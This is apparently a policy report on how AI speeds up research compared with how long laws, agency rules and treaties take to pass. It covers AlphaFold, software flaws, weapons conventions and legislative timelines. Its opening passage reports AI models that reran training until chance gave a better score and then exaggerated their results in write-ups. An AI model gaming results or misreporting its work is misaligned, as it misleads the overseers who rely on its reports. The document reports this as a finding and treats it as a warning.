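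Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training considerably. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that fell outside the rules, 15% remained, apparently from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups.

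Later models probably knew of the human method but still couldn't match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea was a bottleneck as well as having one. But Owen and Bye tested only one kind of invention, and they expect models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reached a similar result by another method. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

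These failures don't rule out a large speedup when people stay involved. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. But the estimate covers a whole organisation, in which researchers choose the ideas and agents do much of the engineering. A hazard project with skilled people could gain from AI in the same way, though probably less if it needs a laboratory.

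### AlphaFold and faster laboratories

Biology offers the best record of what happens after AI transforms a single stage of research. AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind introduced in late 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape almost as accurately as an experiment, at a small fraction of the cost. If finding the shape had been the main obstacle to new drugs, drug research should have sped up noticeably.

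Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no structural information before AlphaFold with proteins that already had a known structure. Basic research on the newly predicted proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on the others. But laboratories still determined structures by experiment at almost the same rate, using the predictions as an aid. Hill and Stein found no evidence so far that early drug development was turning to the newly predicted proteins.

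Two other studies broadly agree. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in work on novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* found only a moderate and mixed effect on patents and clinical articles, often no larger than that of other advances in structural biology. Unlike Hill and Stein, it associated AlphaFold with more experimental work on structures. Both findings could be true if AlphaFold's users did more of this work while the field's total stayed level.

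This evidence fits the view that the bottleneck moved from learning a protein's shape to finding out what a drug does in a living body. It doesn't prove it, because five years may be too short for new drug projects to show up in the data. John Jumper, who helped lead the work on AlphaFold, estimates that it made structural biology about 5 to 10% more efficient, according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026). That is a small gain from an enormous improvement in one task, as Amdahl's law would predict. *Quo Vadis?* lists toxicity, solubility, clinical testing and regulatory approval among the obstacles that remain.

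Much of the remaining time in biomedical research goes to paperwork and working with living material. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Blekhman points out that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months.

One of Blekhman's examples is Robin, an AI system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse that proposed a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin did in hours the reading and analysis that usually take a team weeks or months. A reader commenting on the essay adds that Robin suggested testing with cells taken directly from the retina, but the laboratory used a standard cell line because it could get one sooner.

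But laboratories can become faster too. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, announced a laboratory that goes from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six parts, the drug design, uses AI to do the science. Blekhman credits the speedup to other changes: the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. The 24 hours cover one round of testing, and a drug needs many rounds and then trials in people. Still, an assessor who assumes that every round of animal testing takes months could badly underestimate how fast a well-funded laboratory can work, with or without AI.

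### Software flaws that people can't repair fast enough

The discovery of software flaws is already outpacing the human response. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their programs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that disclosures of flaws had since risen sharply, a sign that AI was finding them in large numbers.

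By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

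Repairs have lagged behind discovery. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the reported flaws therefore had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, because maintainers can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. Some of the reports may also have been recent, leaving maintainers little time to respond.

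The backlog isn't inevitable. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Fixing a flaw requires confirming it, writing a change that doesn't break anything else, and getting users to install it. A large company can assign more engineers and its own AI tools to this work, but a volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings may not even have time to read the reports.

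The ledger measures software repair, which differs from governance lag because a company can fix its own program without a new law. But lawmakers could face a similar backlog, and they have more steps to complete than programmers do.

### Why a misuser's path can be shorter than a product's

Evidence from drug development can make a biological or chemical hazard look further away than it is. A company selling a medicine has to show that it is safe and effective, get a licence, and make every batch to the same standard. Someone who wants to cause harm doesn't have to do any of this, and the toxicity that ends many drug projects wouldn't deter them if they were looking for a poison. They can also ignore the ethics reviews, biosafety approvals and peer review that Blekhman counts among the main delays in research.

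Trials and approvals are mostly delays that AI can't shorten, so AI speeds up the work of a misuser who skips them by a larger factor. Suppose a product takes 100 months: 20 of desk work, 30 in the laboratory and 50 of trials and approvals. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the total falls to 82 months, a speedup of about 1.2. For the misuser, the same AI cuts the total from 50 months to 32, a speedup of nearly 1.6. AI saves 18 months in both cases, but the misuser would have finished in half the time even without it.

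A hazard can also become feasible partway through a legitimate project. Once a laboratory has made a dangerous substance and published the method, others may be able to make it, even if the intended medicine is still ten years from approval. The assessor should therefore measure the path to the first workable version of the hazard.

Physical work still holds misusers back, often more than it does companies. Misusers need materials and equipment that suppliers may refuse to sell them, and practical skill that written instructions rarely convey in full. Secrecy makes feedback slower and more expensive, because they can't openly hire experts, send samples to an outside laboratory or ask colleagues why an experiment failed. A failed attempt might injure them or alert the police. AI can answer some of their questions, but it can't supply the materials or guarantee that its advice will work in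 an improvised laboratory.

### Stating the speedup as a range

METR's estimate for Anthropic is a good model of how to report uncertainty. METR put the speedup at about 2 but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on an index of AI ability had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the increase above the old pace, AI accounts for a speedup of about 1.8.

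An assessor can build a similar range for a hazard by making cautious, middle and fast estimates for each stage. The figures below are invented and use the same 60-month total as before.

| Stage | Months without AI | Cautious | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Design | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Test | 24 | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| Scale-up | 12 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Use | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
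| Total | 60 | 49 | 35.5 | 19.8 |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

If the rulemaking takes 31.8 months, as in the earlier example, and starts on the same day as the research, the rule arrives 17.2 months before the hazard in the cautious case, 3.7 months before it in the middle case and 12 months after it in the fast case. Without AI, the rule would have arrived 12 months before the hazard. A single estimate would not have shown that the rule could plausibly arrive either before or after the hazard. The test stage accounts for more of the difference between the cautious and fast cases than any other stage, so the assessor should investigate it first.

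Several common errors make the speedup look larger than it is. One is counting activity as progress. OpenAI's researchers write more code and run more experiments with AI, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with those measures. Another is applying the speedup of the fastest stage to the whole path, such as treating AlphaFold's gain in predicting protein shapes as an equal gain in making drugs. Assessors can also overestimate the speedup by accepting an AI's own account of its results, which Owen and Bye's test shows is unsafe, or by crediting AI with gains that came from more staff, money or computing power.

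Estimates can also be too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. An estimate should include its date and the models it is based on, because even a careful one may be too low within a few months.

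## Checking whether existing law already covers the hazard

A law can forbid something without naming it. Killing a neighbour with a poison that chemists discovered last week is murder under existing law. So before estimating how long a new rule would take, an assessor should check whether the hazard needs one.

### Four problems that new technology causes for law

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who said he couldn't decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, repeats the joke and adds that existing law often settles questions about new technology without controversy. She sorts the harder cases into four kinds of problem:

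- A new activity may need special rules that ban, limit or encourage it. Nineteenth-century railways, for example, endangered their workers and the communities beside the line.
- It may be uncertain how existing law applies. In vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth, so a rule giving custody to the "mother" no longer identified one person.
- A rule may cover too much or too little. US disability law protected people with a disability, but perhaps not a healthy worker whose genetic test showed a risk of later illness. Congress dealt with that in a separate statute in 2008.
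- A rule may be obsolete because its premise is no longer true. Marchant's example of the Delaney Clause, the old US ban on cancer-causing food additives, fits here.

Lists of dangerous substances often cover too little, because officials can list only what they know about. Bennett Moses uses a ban on vehicles in a park to explain why better drafting can't fully solve this. The ban would cover an imaginary "bubble car" that is silent and clean and bounces harmlessly off people, but it might miss a noisy "hover car" that flies above the grass. The city could instead write its goal into the rule by forbidding disturbing noise, which would cover the hover car. But that rule is less clear than the vehicle ban, because a driver may not know whether a court will find her engine disturbing. Bennett Moses thinks it is virtually impossible to write a rule that is both perfectly clear and perfectly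 aimed at its goal.

### Weapons treaties that ban a purpose

The main treaties on biological and chemical weapons base their bans on purpose. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, a state may never develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, and it forbids states to make or keep such chemicals as weapons. Under this test, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, a vaccine company may keep a few vials of a virus, but a government may not grow tonnes of it for its army.

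A new agent that a state makes as a weapon is therefore illegal from the first day. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents built from synthetic DNA or RNA, which the negotiators did not have in mind. Besides the convention's wording, the paper cites later agreements among the member states that extend the ban to artificially created agents and their components. It also notes that the International Court of Justice has applied the general law of armed conflict to nuclear weapons, reasoning that this law covers all weapons.

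In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. No Novichok was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals for close monitoring. Chemistry World explains that the attack still broke the treaty, as did the use of chlorine in Syria, though chlorine isn't on the list either.

Some specialists nevertheless think the biological treaty's definition is falling behind. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a competition paper, accepts that the definition is broad but argues that new technology is creating an "accountability vacuum". It proposes extending the treaty to infrastructure damage and to threats that combine hacking with biology. The treaty may have a gap here, because a hacker who sabotages a laboratory's safety systems may never possess a biological agent.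 But the ban already applies to a state that uses AI to design a new pathogen as a weapon, and the difficulty there is detecting the violation.

A test based on purpose does little to restrict well-intentioned research. A laboratory that creates a dangerous virus while working on a vaccine has a peaceful justification, even if the virus later escapes or someone recreates it from the published method. Both treaties bind states, so national law determines whether a private person has committed a crime. The United Nations Security Council addressed this in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to adopt and enforce laws against private individuals and groups making such weapons.

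### Licensing, screening, inspection and money

The Chemical Weapons Convention broadly bans toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons. Inspectors can measure how much of a chemical a factory holds but can't see what its owner intends to do with it, so the convention also uses a clearer but narrower list of specific chemicals. States must declare the most dangerous listed chemicals and let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitor them, down to milligram quantities. Listing the Novichoks added declaration and verification requirements to the existing ban, according to Arms Control Today.

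Those additions needed new decisions. Member states adopted one of the Novichok changes on 27 November 2019, in the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). It took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW notice, 2019), 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Even then, the treaty did not specify what states had to declare after a change to the list, and the OPCW (2020) had to issue guidance based on the existing provisions.

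The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspection system, although its members have set up a working group on subjects including verification and national implementation (GCSP, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). The treaty requires each state to take "any necessary measures" to prevent the making of biological weapons, but each government decides which measures are necessary.

Their choices have left some gaps. Alexanian and colleagues reviewed export rules in the countries they knew to have DNA synthesis companies, and found that all of them control the export of some genetic material from dangerous organisms. But the domestic lists in Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea name whole pathogens and don't explicitly include synthetic DNA. A company in one of these countries might need a licence to send a DNA sequence abroad but face no equivalent control on sending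 it within the country. The US domestic list does include genetic material, but for viruses it covers only sequences that can produce infectious virus on their own. Only about 40% of UN members have export control lists for biological materials.

A government can also have the law it needs but lack the staff to apply it. In his essay for The Bridge, Thierer quotes Peter Marks of the US Food and Drug Administration, who said his agency didn't have the capacity to go after hundreds of "rogue" stem cell clinics at once. Thierer offers this as an example of the pacing problem, but a new prohibition would not have fixed the shortage of capacity Marks was complaining about.

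Officials sometimes don't follow existing law, so an assessor who only reads the statutes can miss failures to comply with them. In the 1980s the Reagan administration chose to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing statutes. According to *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay by Sheila Jasanoff and two colleagues in *Issues in Science and Technology*, when US officials approved genetically modified crops, activists had to sue to make them comply with existing requirements such as environmental impact statements.

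### Liability and general safety duties

Weapons law does little to address carelessness, but other general laws can help. A laboratory that negligently lets a new pathogen escape may have to compensate the people harmed, whether or not the pathogen is on any list. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that such general-purpose tools of the common law, which judges develop case by case, are the most powerful means of governing new technology. It contends that special statutes protect established companies and are brittle.

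That argument works best for harms that are limited and easy to trace. After an outbreak, victims may be unable to prove which laboratory the pathogen came from. A company with $10 million in assets can't pay a $10 billion judgment, so the threat of one gives it little more reason to be careful than the threat of a $10 million judgment. Liability also does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or remain unidentified.

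Some general duties apply before anyone is hurt. US employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and this duty doesn't depend on a list of substances. The limit to "recognised" hazards is a weakness, though, because a truly new hazard may not qualify until experts know about it.

Prior approval goes further, because it can cover products that nobody has invented yet, as the US requirement to prove a drug safe and effective before selling it does for new medicines. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* points out that this avoids writing rules without knowing what will be developed, but creates a barrier that some innovators can't overcome. Prior approval also works only on people who apply for it, and misusers don't, although the companies that sell them equipment might need a licence.

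### Whether law really lags, and whether lag is harmful

The weapons treaties support a broader objection to the pacing problem. In one respect the law came first, because the biological ban was in force decades before DNA synthesis became cheap. Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, has long rejected the story that science leads and law follows. In *Making Order* (2007), she traces it to the sociologist William Ogburn, who argued in the 1920s that connected institutions develop at different speeds. She thinks the story persists partly because judges present new ideas as applications of old rules, which makes legal invention easy to overlook.

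Jasanoff's best example is *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the 1980 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium. The chief justice wrote that a ruling on patents could no more stop scientists than King Canute could command the tides. But the ruling in effect created a new kind of commodity, and Jasanoff says it greatly affected investment and research. Her alternative view, which she calls co-production, is that law and science shape each other. *How the State Built This AI Moment* (2023), by Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm in The New Atlantis, applies her criticism to AI, which governments have promoted with research grants, tax breaks and national strategies.

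Jasanoff's criticism of treating law and technology as two runners in a race has a practical use, because a government that funds risky research can attach safety conditions to the grant before the work begins. But an assessor can't learn from a general account of how law shapes science whether a DNA company has to check its orders this year. Bennett Moses shares Jasanoff's suspicion of the race image but still finds "an important insight" in it, because new technology does cause legal problems. For a single hazard, the assessor can look up the date of the relevant duty, which may well be late.

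Thierer accepts that law lags behind technology and thinks this is often good. He generally agrees with innovation advocates who speak of a "pacing benefit", because old rules have less chance to hold back useful inventions. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post for the Technology Liberation Front blog, he complains that scholars who call for early control rarely say what they would do, and he expects societies to "muddle through" as they have before. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, adds that changing the regulatory system for every innovation risks getting governance wrong.

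The best reply is a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980 and that Thierer himself quotes. People can't foresee a technology's effects while it is easy to change, and by the time they can, changing it is expensive and slow. Crootof and Ard argue in *Structuring Techlaw* that a permissive approach also shifts the burden of getting rules made from the people who profit from a technology to the people it harms, who may be too scattered or politically weak to succeed.

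Muddling through also works only if a society can survive its mistakes and learn from them, which is a reasonable assumption for a new phone app but not for a pathogen that spreads between people. Thierer concedes that some harms are serious enough to need oversight. His argument is therefore a good reason to keep controls narrow, but not to leave a weapon uncontrolled. Bans based on purpose already partly address his concern because they allow peaceful uses.

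### Telling a missing ban from missing enforcement

An assessor can work through the following questions for each hazard and each country.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does a law in force forbid the act, whatever substance or method someone uses? | The ban is missing, and a legislature or a treaty has to supply it. |
| Does that law bind private people as well as states? | The ban is incomplete, and a national statute can extend it. |
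| Does any law apply to careless people who mean no harm? | The hazard needs a safety duty or a liability rule, because weapons law won't reach them. |
| Does anyone have to license, screen or inspect the work in advance? | Prevention needs a new rule, which an agency may be able to make under an existing statute. |
| Do the responsible officials have the staff and money to act? | The rules are in place, and the remaining decision is about the budget. |

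The answers determine which lag to measure. For the Novichoks, the ban on developing and keeping them took effect in 1997, and the duties that come with listing took effect in 2020. Both dates were late, because the chemicals are older than the treaty. If a chemist invents a different nerve agent next year, the ban will apply immediately in countries that have fully implemented the treaty, however fast research moves, but monitoring could still lag by years. An estimate of the danger from legal delay would therefore be much too high if it dated the ban to 2020, and too low if it assumed that the 1997 ban gave full protection.

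The same distinction matters in the invented example, in which AI left a gap of 16.8 months between the hazard and the agency's rule. If no existing law bans the weapon, people can lawfully make it throughout the gap. If a general ban is already in force and the new rule would only add screening, making the weapon is a crime throughout, but suppliers have no duty to check who is buying the materials until the gap ends.

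Existing law also affects how fast the backlog grows. In the earlier example, eight hazards arrived each year and lawmakers could finish only about three rules. If general bans cover six of the eight, lawmakers can keep up with the other two. But if each of those six still needs its own screening or inspection rule, the backlog grows as fast as before, and it consists mostly of illegal weapons that nobody is required to look for.

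## Measuring how long laws, rules and treaties take

A hazard that existing law doesn't cover needs a new rule, and published figures for how long that takes vary widely. Averages for the most expensive US agency rules range from about two and a half years across all agencies to more than twelve years at the workplace safety agency. Some treaties have entered into force within a year, and others never have. To make a realistic estimate, an assessor has to find past measures similar to the one needed and check how the time was measured.

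### When the clock starts and stops

Official statistics don't measure the governance lag directly, because they count the time between procedural dates. In its activity report for 2019–2024, the European Parliament counts from the proposal by the European Commission, the EU's executive, to the signing of the act by the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. This leaves out the Commission's preparatory work and the two or three weeks that usually pass between signing and publication.

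The choice of start date can more than double the measured time. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of 93 months from the first public sign of work to the final rule, and 39 months from the published draft to the final rule.

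The first public sign of work on a rule may come long after the hazard appears. When OSHA began work on a new silica standard in 1997, doctors had known for generations that silica dust scars the lungs. In such cases, official durations understate the lag between the hazard and the rule. They overstate it when officials start work before the hazard is possible in practice, because part of the rulemaking happens before anyone is in danger.

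### Averages, medians and proposals that never pass

A few very slow measures can pull an average well above the typical time. The 16 US rules in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) took about four years on average, but the slowest took nearly 14. Without that rule, the average would be about 3.3 years. *Environmental ratification moves* (2024), a study of 51 treaties, uses medians because a minority of states ratify very late. A median better describes how long a typical rule takes, but an assessor using Little's law needs the mean, because a rule that takes 14 years stays in the queue that whole time.

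Counting only the measures that passed is a more serious error, as the EU's figures for the parliamentary term that began in July 2019 show. Acts that the Parliament and the Council agreed at first reading had taken 13 months on average by December 2022, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024). The average was 15 months after four and a half years, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Co-decision procedure* (2024), and 17 months by the end of the term. It could have risen even if the institutions worked no more slowly, because quick files finish first and an early count includes few slow ones. Urgent pandemic laws early in the term may also have lowered the first figure.

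The final count still omits the slowest cases. The European Parliament left 119 proposals for its successor when it stopped work before the 2024 elections, according to its *Pending draft legislation at the end of 9th term*. The Commission withdrew another 43 during the term. One of the pending proposals, on social security for people who move between countries, dates from 2016. Negotiators twice reached a provisional agreement on it, but the member states' representatives rejected both.

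In the United States, members of the 116th Congress (2019–2021) introduced 16,601 bills and resolutions, and only 2% became law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The work of the 116th Congress*. Many of the proposals were never serious attempts to legislate, but the average time taken by the successful 2% still doesn't show how likely a proposal is to become law. An assessor should estimate that chance separately, ideally by taking all comparable proposals from a given year and calculating what share was in force one, two and five years later.

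### Statutes in the EU, the United States and Ukraine

Most EU acts now pass at first reading, meaning the Parliament and the Council agree on a text in the first round. Acts passed this way took an average of 17 months in 2019–2024, compared with 39 months for those that went to a second reading and 20 months for all acts.

Individual files vary widely around these averages. Files under the Parliament's urgent procedure took 1.7 months on average, and excluding them raises the overall average from 20 months to 24. The European Parliament reports that the rules for the EU's digital COVID certificate passed in three months. A directive on women on company boards was blocked in the Council for ten years before negotiators agreed on it in June 2022. The time taken also varies by subject. In the European Parliament's *Activity Report on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, which covers 2014–2016,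 trade committee files averaged 12 months, compared with 18 to 30 for the other busy committees.

The 39-month figure partly reflects the electoral calendar. About half of the second-reading files in 2019–2024 concerned EU spending programmes. The outgoing Parliament had voted on them just before the 2019 election, and the new one then had to finish the negotiations. A proposal on a new pathogen could be delayed in the same way if it arrived in the last year of a term.

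An average for Congress would be harder to interpret, because unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress. No bill can take much more than two years, and a sponsor who tries again starts with a new bill and a new date. For example, Representative Louise Slaughter introduced her first bill against discrimination over genetic test results in 1995. A law was enacted 13 years later, in 2008, but the average would count only the 16 months after the final bill was introduced in January 2007.

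Each Congress also passes many of its laws near the end of its two-year term. The Pew Research Center found that the 116th Congress passed 151 of its 344 laws, or 44%, in its final two months. A bill that is ready in March of the second year may still wait until December for a vote.

*Passage of draft laws during the 14th session* reports that Ukraine's parliament took an average of 63 days to pass bills completely at first reading and 382 days to pass those that needed a second, with 264 of those days falling between the two readings. Even the longer figure is about a third of the EU's average for second-reading files, but Ukraine's government doesn't have to reach agreement with 27 member states.

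### US agency rules

GAO chose its 16 rules at random from important rules that four agencies issued between January 2006 and May 2008, taking two from each of eight offices. The quickest took about a year. Federal agencies issued more than 7,000 rules in that period, and GAO warned that its sample didn't represent all agencies or rules. It used case studies because the agencies had little systematic data on how long their rules took.

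The consumer group Public Citizen used a much larger data set, more than 20 years of the government's twice-yearly agenda of planned rules. It looked mainly at "economically significant" rules, roughly those with an effect of at least $100 million a year. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) reports that these rules took 2.4 years on average. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* rounds this to 2.5 and says the count starts when a rule first appears on the agenda. The Environmental Protection Agency took almost four years, and OSHA took 12.5.

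The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) most important rules from 2000 to 2012 took a median of 7.3 years, according to a study by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reported in Medical Xpress' *Quantifying the FDA's rulemaking delays highlights the need for transparency* (2014).

Several differences explain why these figures are so far apart:

- The FDA study includes the phase before the agency publishes a draft, when much of the work takes place.
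- Public Citizen's average covers every agency. Many economically significant rules are routine updates, such as Medicare payment rates, that officials have to finish every year. A first rule on a new hazard is unlikely to go that quickly.
- GAO's 93 months for OSHA, or almost eight years, covers all of its significant standards, whereas Public Citizen's 12.5 years covers only the most expensive.

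The FDA's mean was probably even longer than its median of 7.3 years, because a few very slow rules usually pull the mean above the median. The use of a median therefore doesn't help explain the FDA's high figure.

An assessor should look for the rules most like the one needed. Public Citizen's average rises to 4.4 years for rules that began with an advance notice, an extra round in which the agency asks the public for information before drafting. The wait may be shorter if Congress or a court has set a deadline. OSHA averaged about 55 months on the nine standards with timetables set by statute or court order, and GAO's figures imply an average of about 100 months for the other 49. But Congress exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures, so the deadlines may explain only part of the difference.

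None of these US figures covers a rule finished after June 2016, and GAO's OSHA series stops in 2010. An assessor in 2026 should therefore look up the dates of several recent rules from the responsible agency before relying on any of these averages.

### Negotiating, ratifying and entering into force

A treaty can move quickly through one stage and slowly through the next, so an assessor should time each stage separately. Governments negotiated the Paris Agreement on climate change in four years, from a mandate in 2011 to adoption in December 2015. The World Health Organization's members negotiated the Pandemic Agreement in about three and a half years and adopted it in May 2025. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate.

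Ratification raises the same problem as unfinished bills, because an average for the states that have ratified leaves out all those that haven't. A yearly ratification rate avoids this by including the states still outside the treaty:

rate in a given year = states that ratify that year ÷ states that had not ratified before it

A dataset of 255 environmental treaties that opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000 gives very low rates. In the year a treaty opened, 1.8% of states ratified it. In each of the next two years, 2.3% of the remaining states did so. The rate then fell to about 1% a year from the fourth year to the fifteenth, and after that it was close to zero. Together, these rates mean that about 90% of states were still outside the average treaty after five years:

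0.982 × 0.977 × 0.977 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.90

The average number of ratifications was three after one year, eight after two and 17 after five. A global weapons ban would gain ratifications faster than this, because more than half of the treaties mainly concern one region. Still, the falling rate suggests that states that don't ratify in the first few years may not do so for a long time.

Ratification times also vary widely between treaties. In *Environmental ratification moves*, the median delay between a treaty's adoption and a state's ratification ranges from 328 days for the Paris Agreement to 4,812 days, or about 13 years, for the UN convention on shared rivers and lakes. These medians include only states that ratified. By October 2023, the 198 states in the study had completed 4,467 of about 10,100 possible ratifications across 51 treaties. Some of the rest were never likely, since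 a few of the treaties are regional.

*Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) measured how long 61 environmental treaties took to bind each European state that joined them. The average was 4.2 years from adoption. Treaties on air and the ozone layer averaged 2.5 years, and those on river and sea pollution averaged 5.2. An earlier study that Korula cites found an average of 5.8 years for 33 international agreements.

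Korula's average is probably too low as a forecast, because she included only treaties that had already entered into force. This excluded the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which was still not in force in 1992, ten years after its adoption. Weapons treaties have taken about as long as her average or somewhat less. The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force just under three years after it opened for signature, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took a little over four.

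### The Paris Agreement and the nuclear test ban

The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than 11 months after its adoption. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force three decades later. Yet formal negotiations on the test ban took less than three years, which was less time than those on the Paris Agreement.

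Much of the contrast comes from the conditions for entry into force. The Paris Agreement needed at least 55 parties producing at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Many combinations of countries could meet that condition, so no single government could block the agreement. The test ban needs ratification by 44 listed states, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, and any one of them can keep the treaty out of force indefinitely. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

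More than 55 states ratified the nuclear test ban within five years, so it would have entered into force by 2001 if it had required ratification by any 55 states. But it would then have bound mostly states that had no nuclear weapons to test. A lower threshold brings a treaty into force sooner but doesn't make reluctant states consent, so an assessor should ask whether the treaty will bind the states where the hazard is most likely to arise.

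### From entry into force to compliance

A binding rule may take years to change what people do, even after it is adopted. OSHA finished its silica standard in 2016, but many employers outside construction had until June 2018 to comply, 21 years after the agency began work on it. An EU directive usually gives member states time, often about two years, to write its requirements into their own law.

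Treaties can take longer still. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and gave states ten years to destroy their stocks. The United States, which had one of the two largest declared stockpiles, finished in July 2023, after 26 years. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for at least 15 years.

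Entry into force is also a poor guide to what states do. *Environmental ratification moves* notes that greenhouse gas emissions were still growing eight years after the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target. The test ban has never entered into force, so its governance lag is still growing, but in the 25 years after 1998 only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon. A treaty can therefore influence governments before it binds them.

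### Ranges for an estimate

The table lists the durations most useful for comparison. The start and end dates differ between rows, so the durations can't be strictly ranked.

| Measure and sample | What is timed | Typical time | Range or extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU acts, urgent procedure, 2019–2024 | Proposal to signing | 1.7 months (mean) | Included in the first-reading average below |
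| EU acts, first reading, 2019–2024 | Proposal to signing | 17 months (mean) | 20 months without urgent files |
| EU acts, second reading, 2019–2024 | Proposal to signing | 39 months (mean) | Ten years blocked in the Council for one directive |
| Ukrainian statutes, two readings, one recent session | Registration to adoption | 12.6 months (mean) | Slowest of the 11 sessions compared |
| US federal statutes | Introduction to enactment | Depends on the date of the final bill | About 2 years at most for one bill, 13 years for one repeated effort |
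| US economically significant rules, to June 2016 | First agenda listing to final rule | 2.4 years (mean) | 12.5 years at OSHA |
| 16 important US rules, 2006–2008 | Start of work to final rule | 4 years (mean) | About 1 to nearly 14 years |
| FDA's most important rules, 2000–2012 | Pre-draft phase to final rule | 7.3 years (median) | Longer for rules with a cost-benefit analysis |
| 58 OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public sign of work to final rule | 7.8 years (mean) | 15 months to 19 years |
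| 61 environmental treaties, European states, 1972–1992 | Adoption to entry into force for each state | 4.2 years (mean) | 3.0 to 6.5 years, depending on the country |
| 51 environmental treaties, 1958–2018 | Adoption to a state's ratification | Varies by treaty | Medians from 11 months to 13 years |

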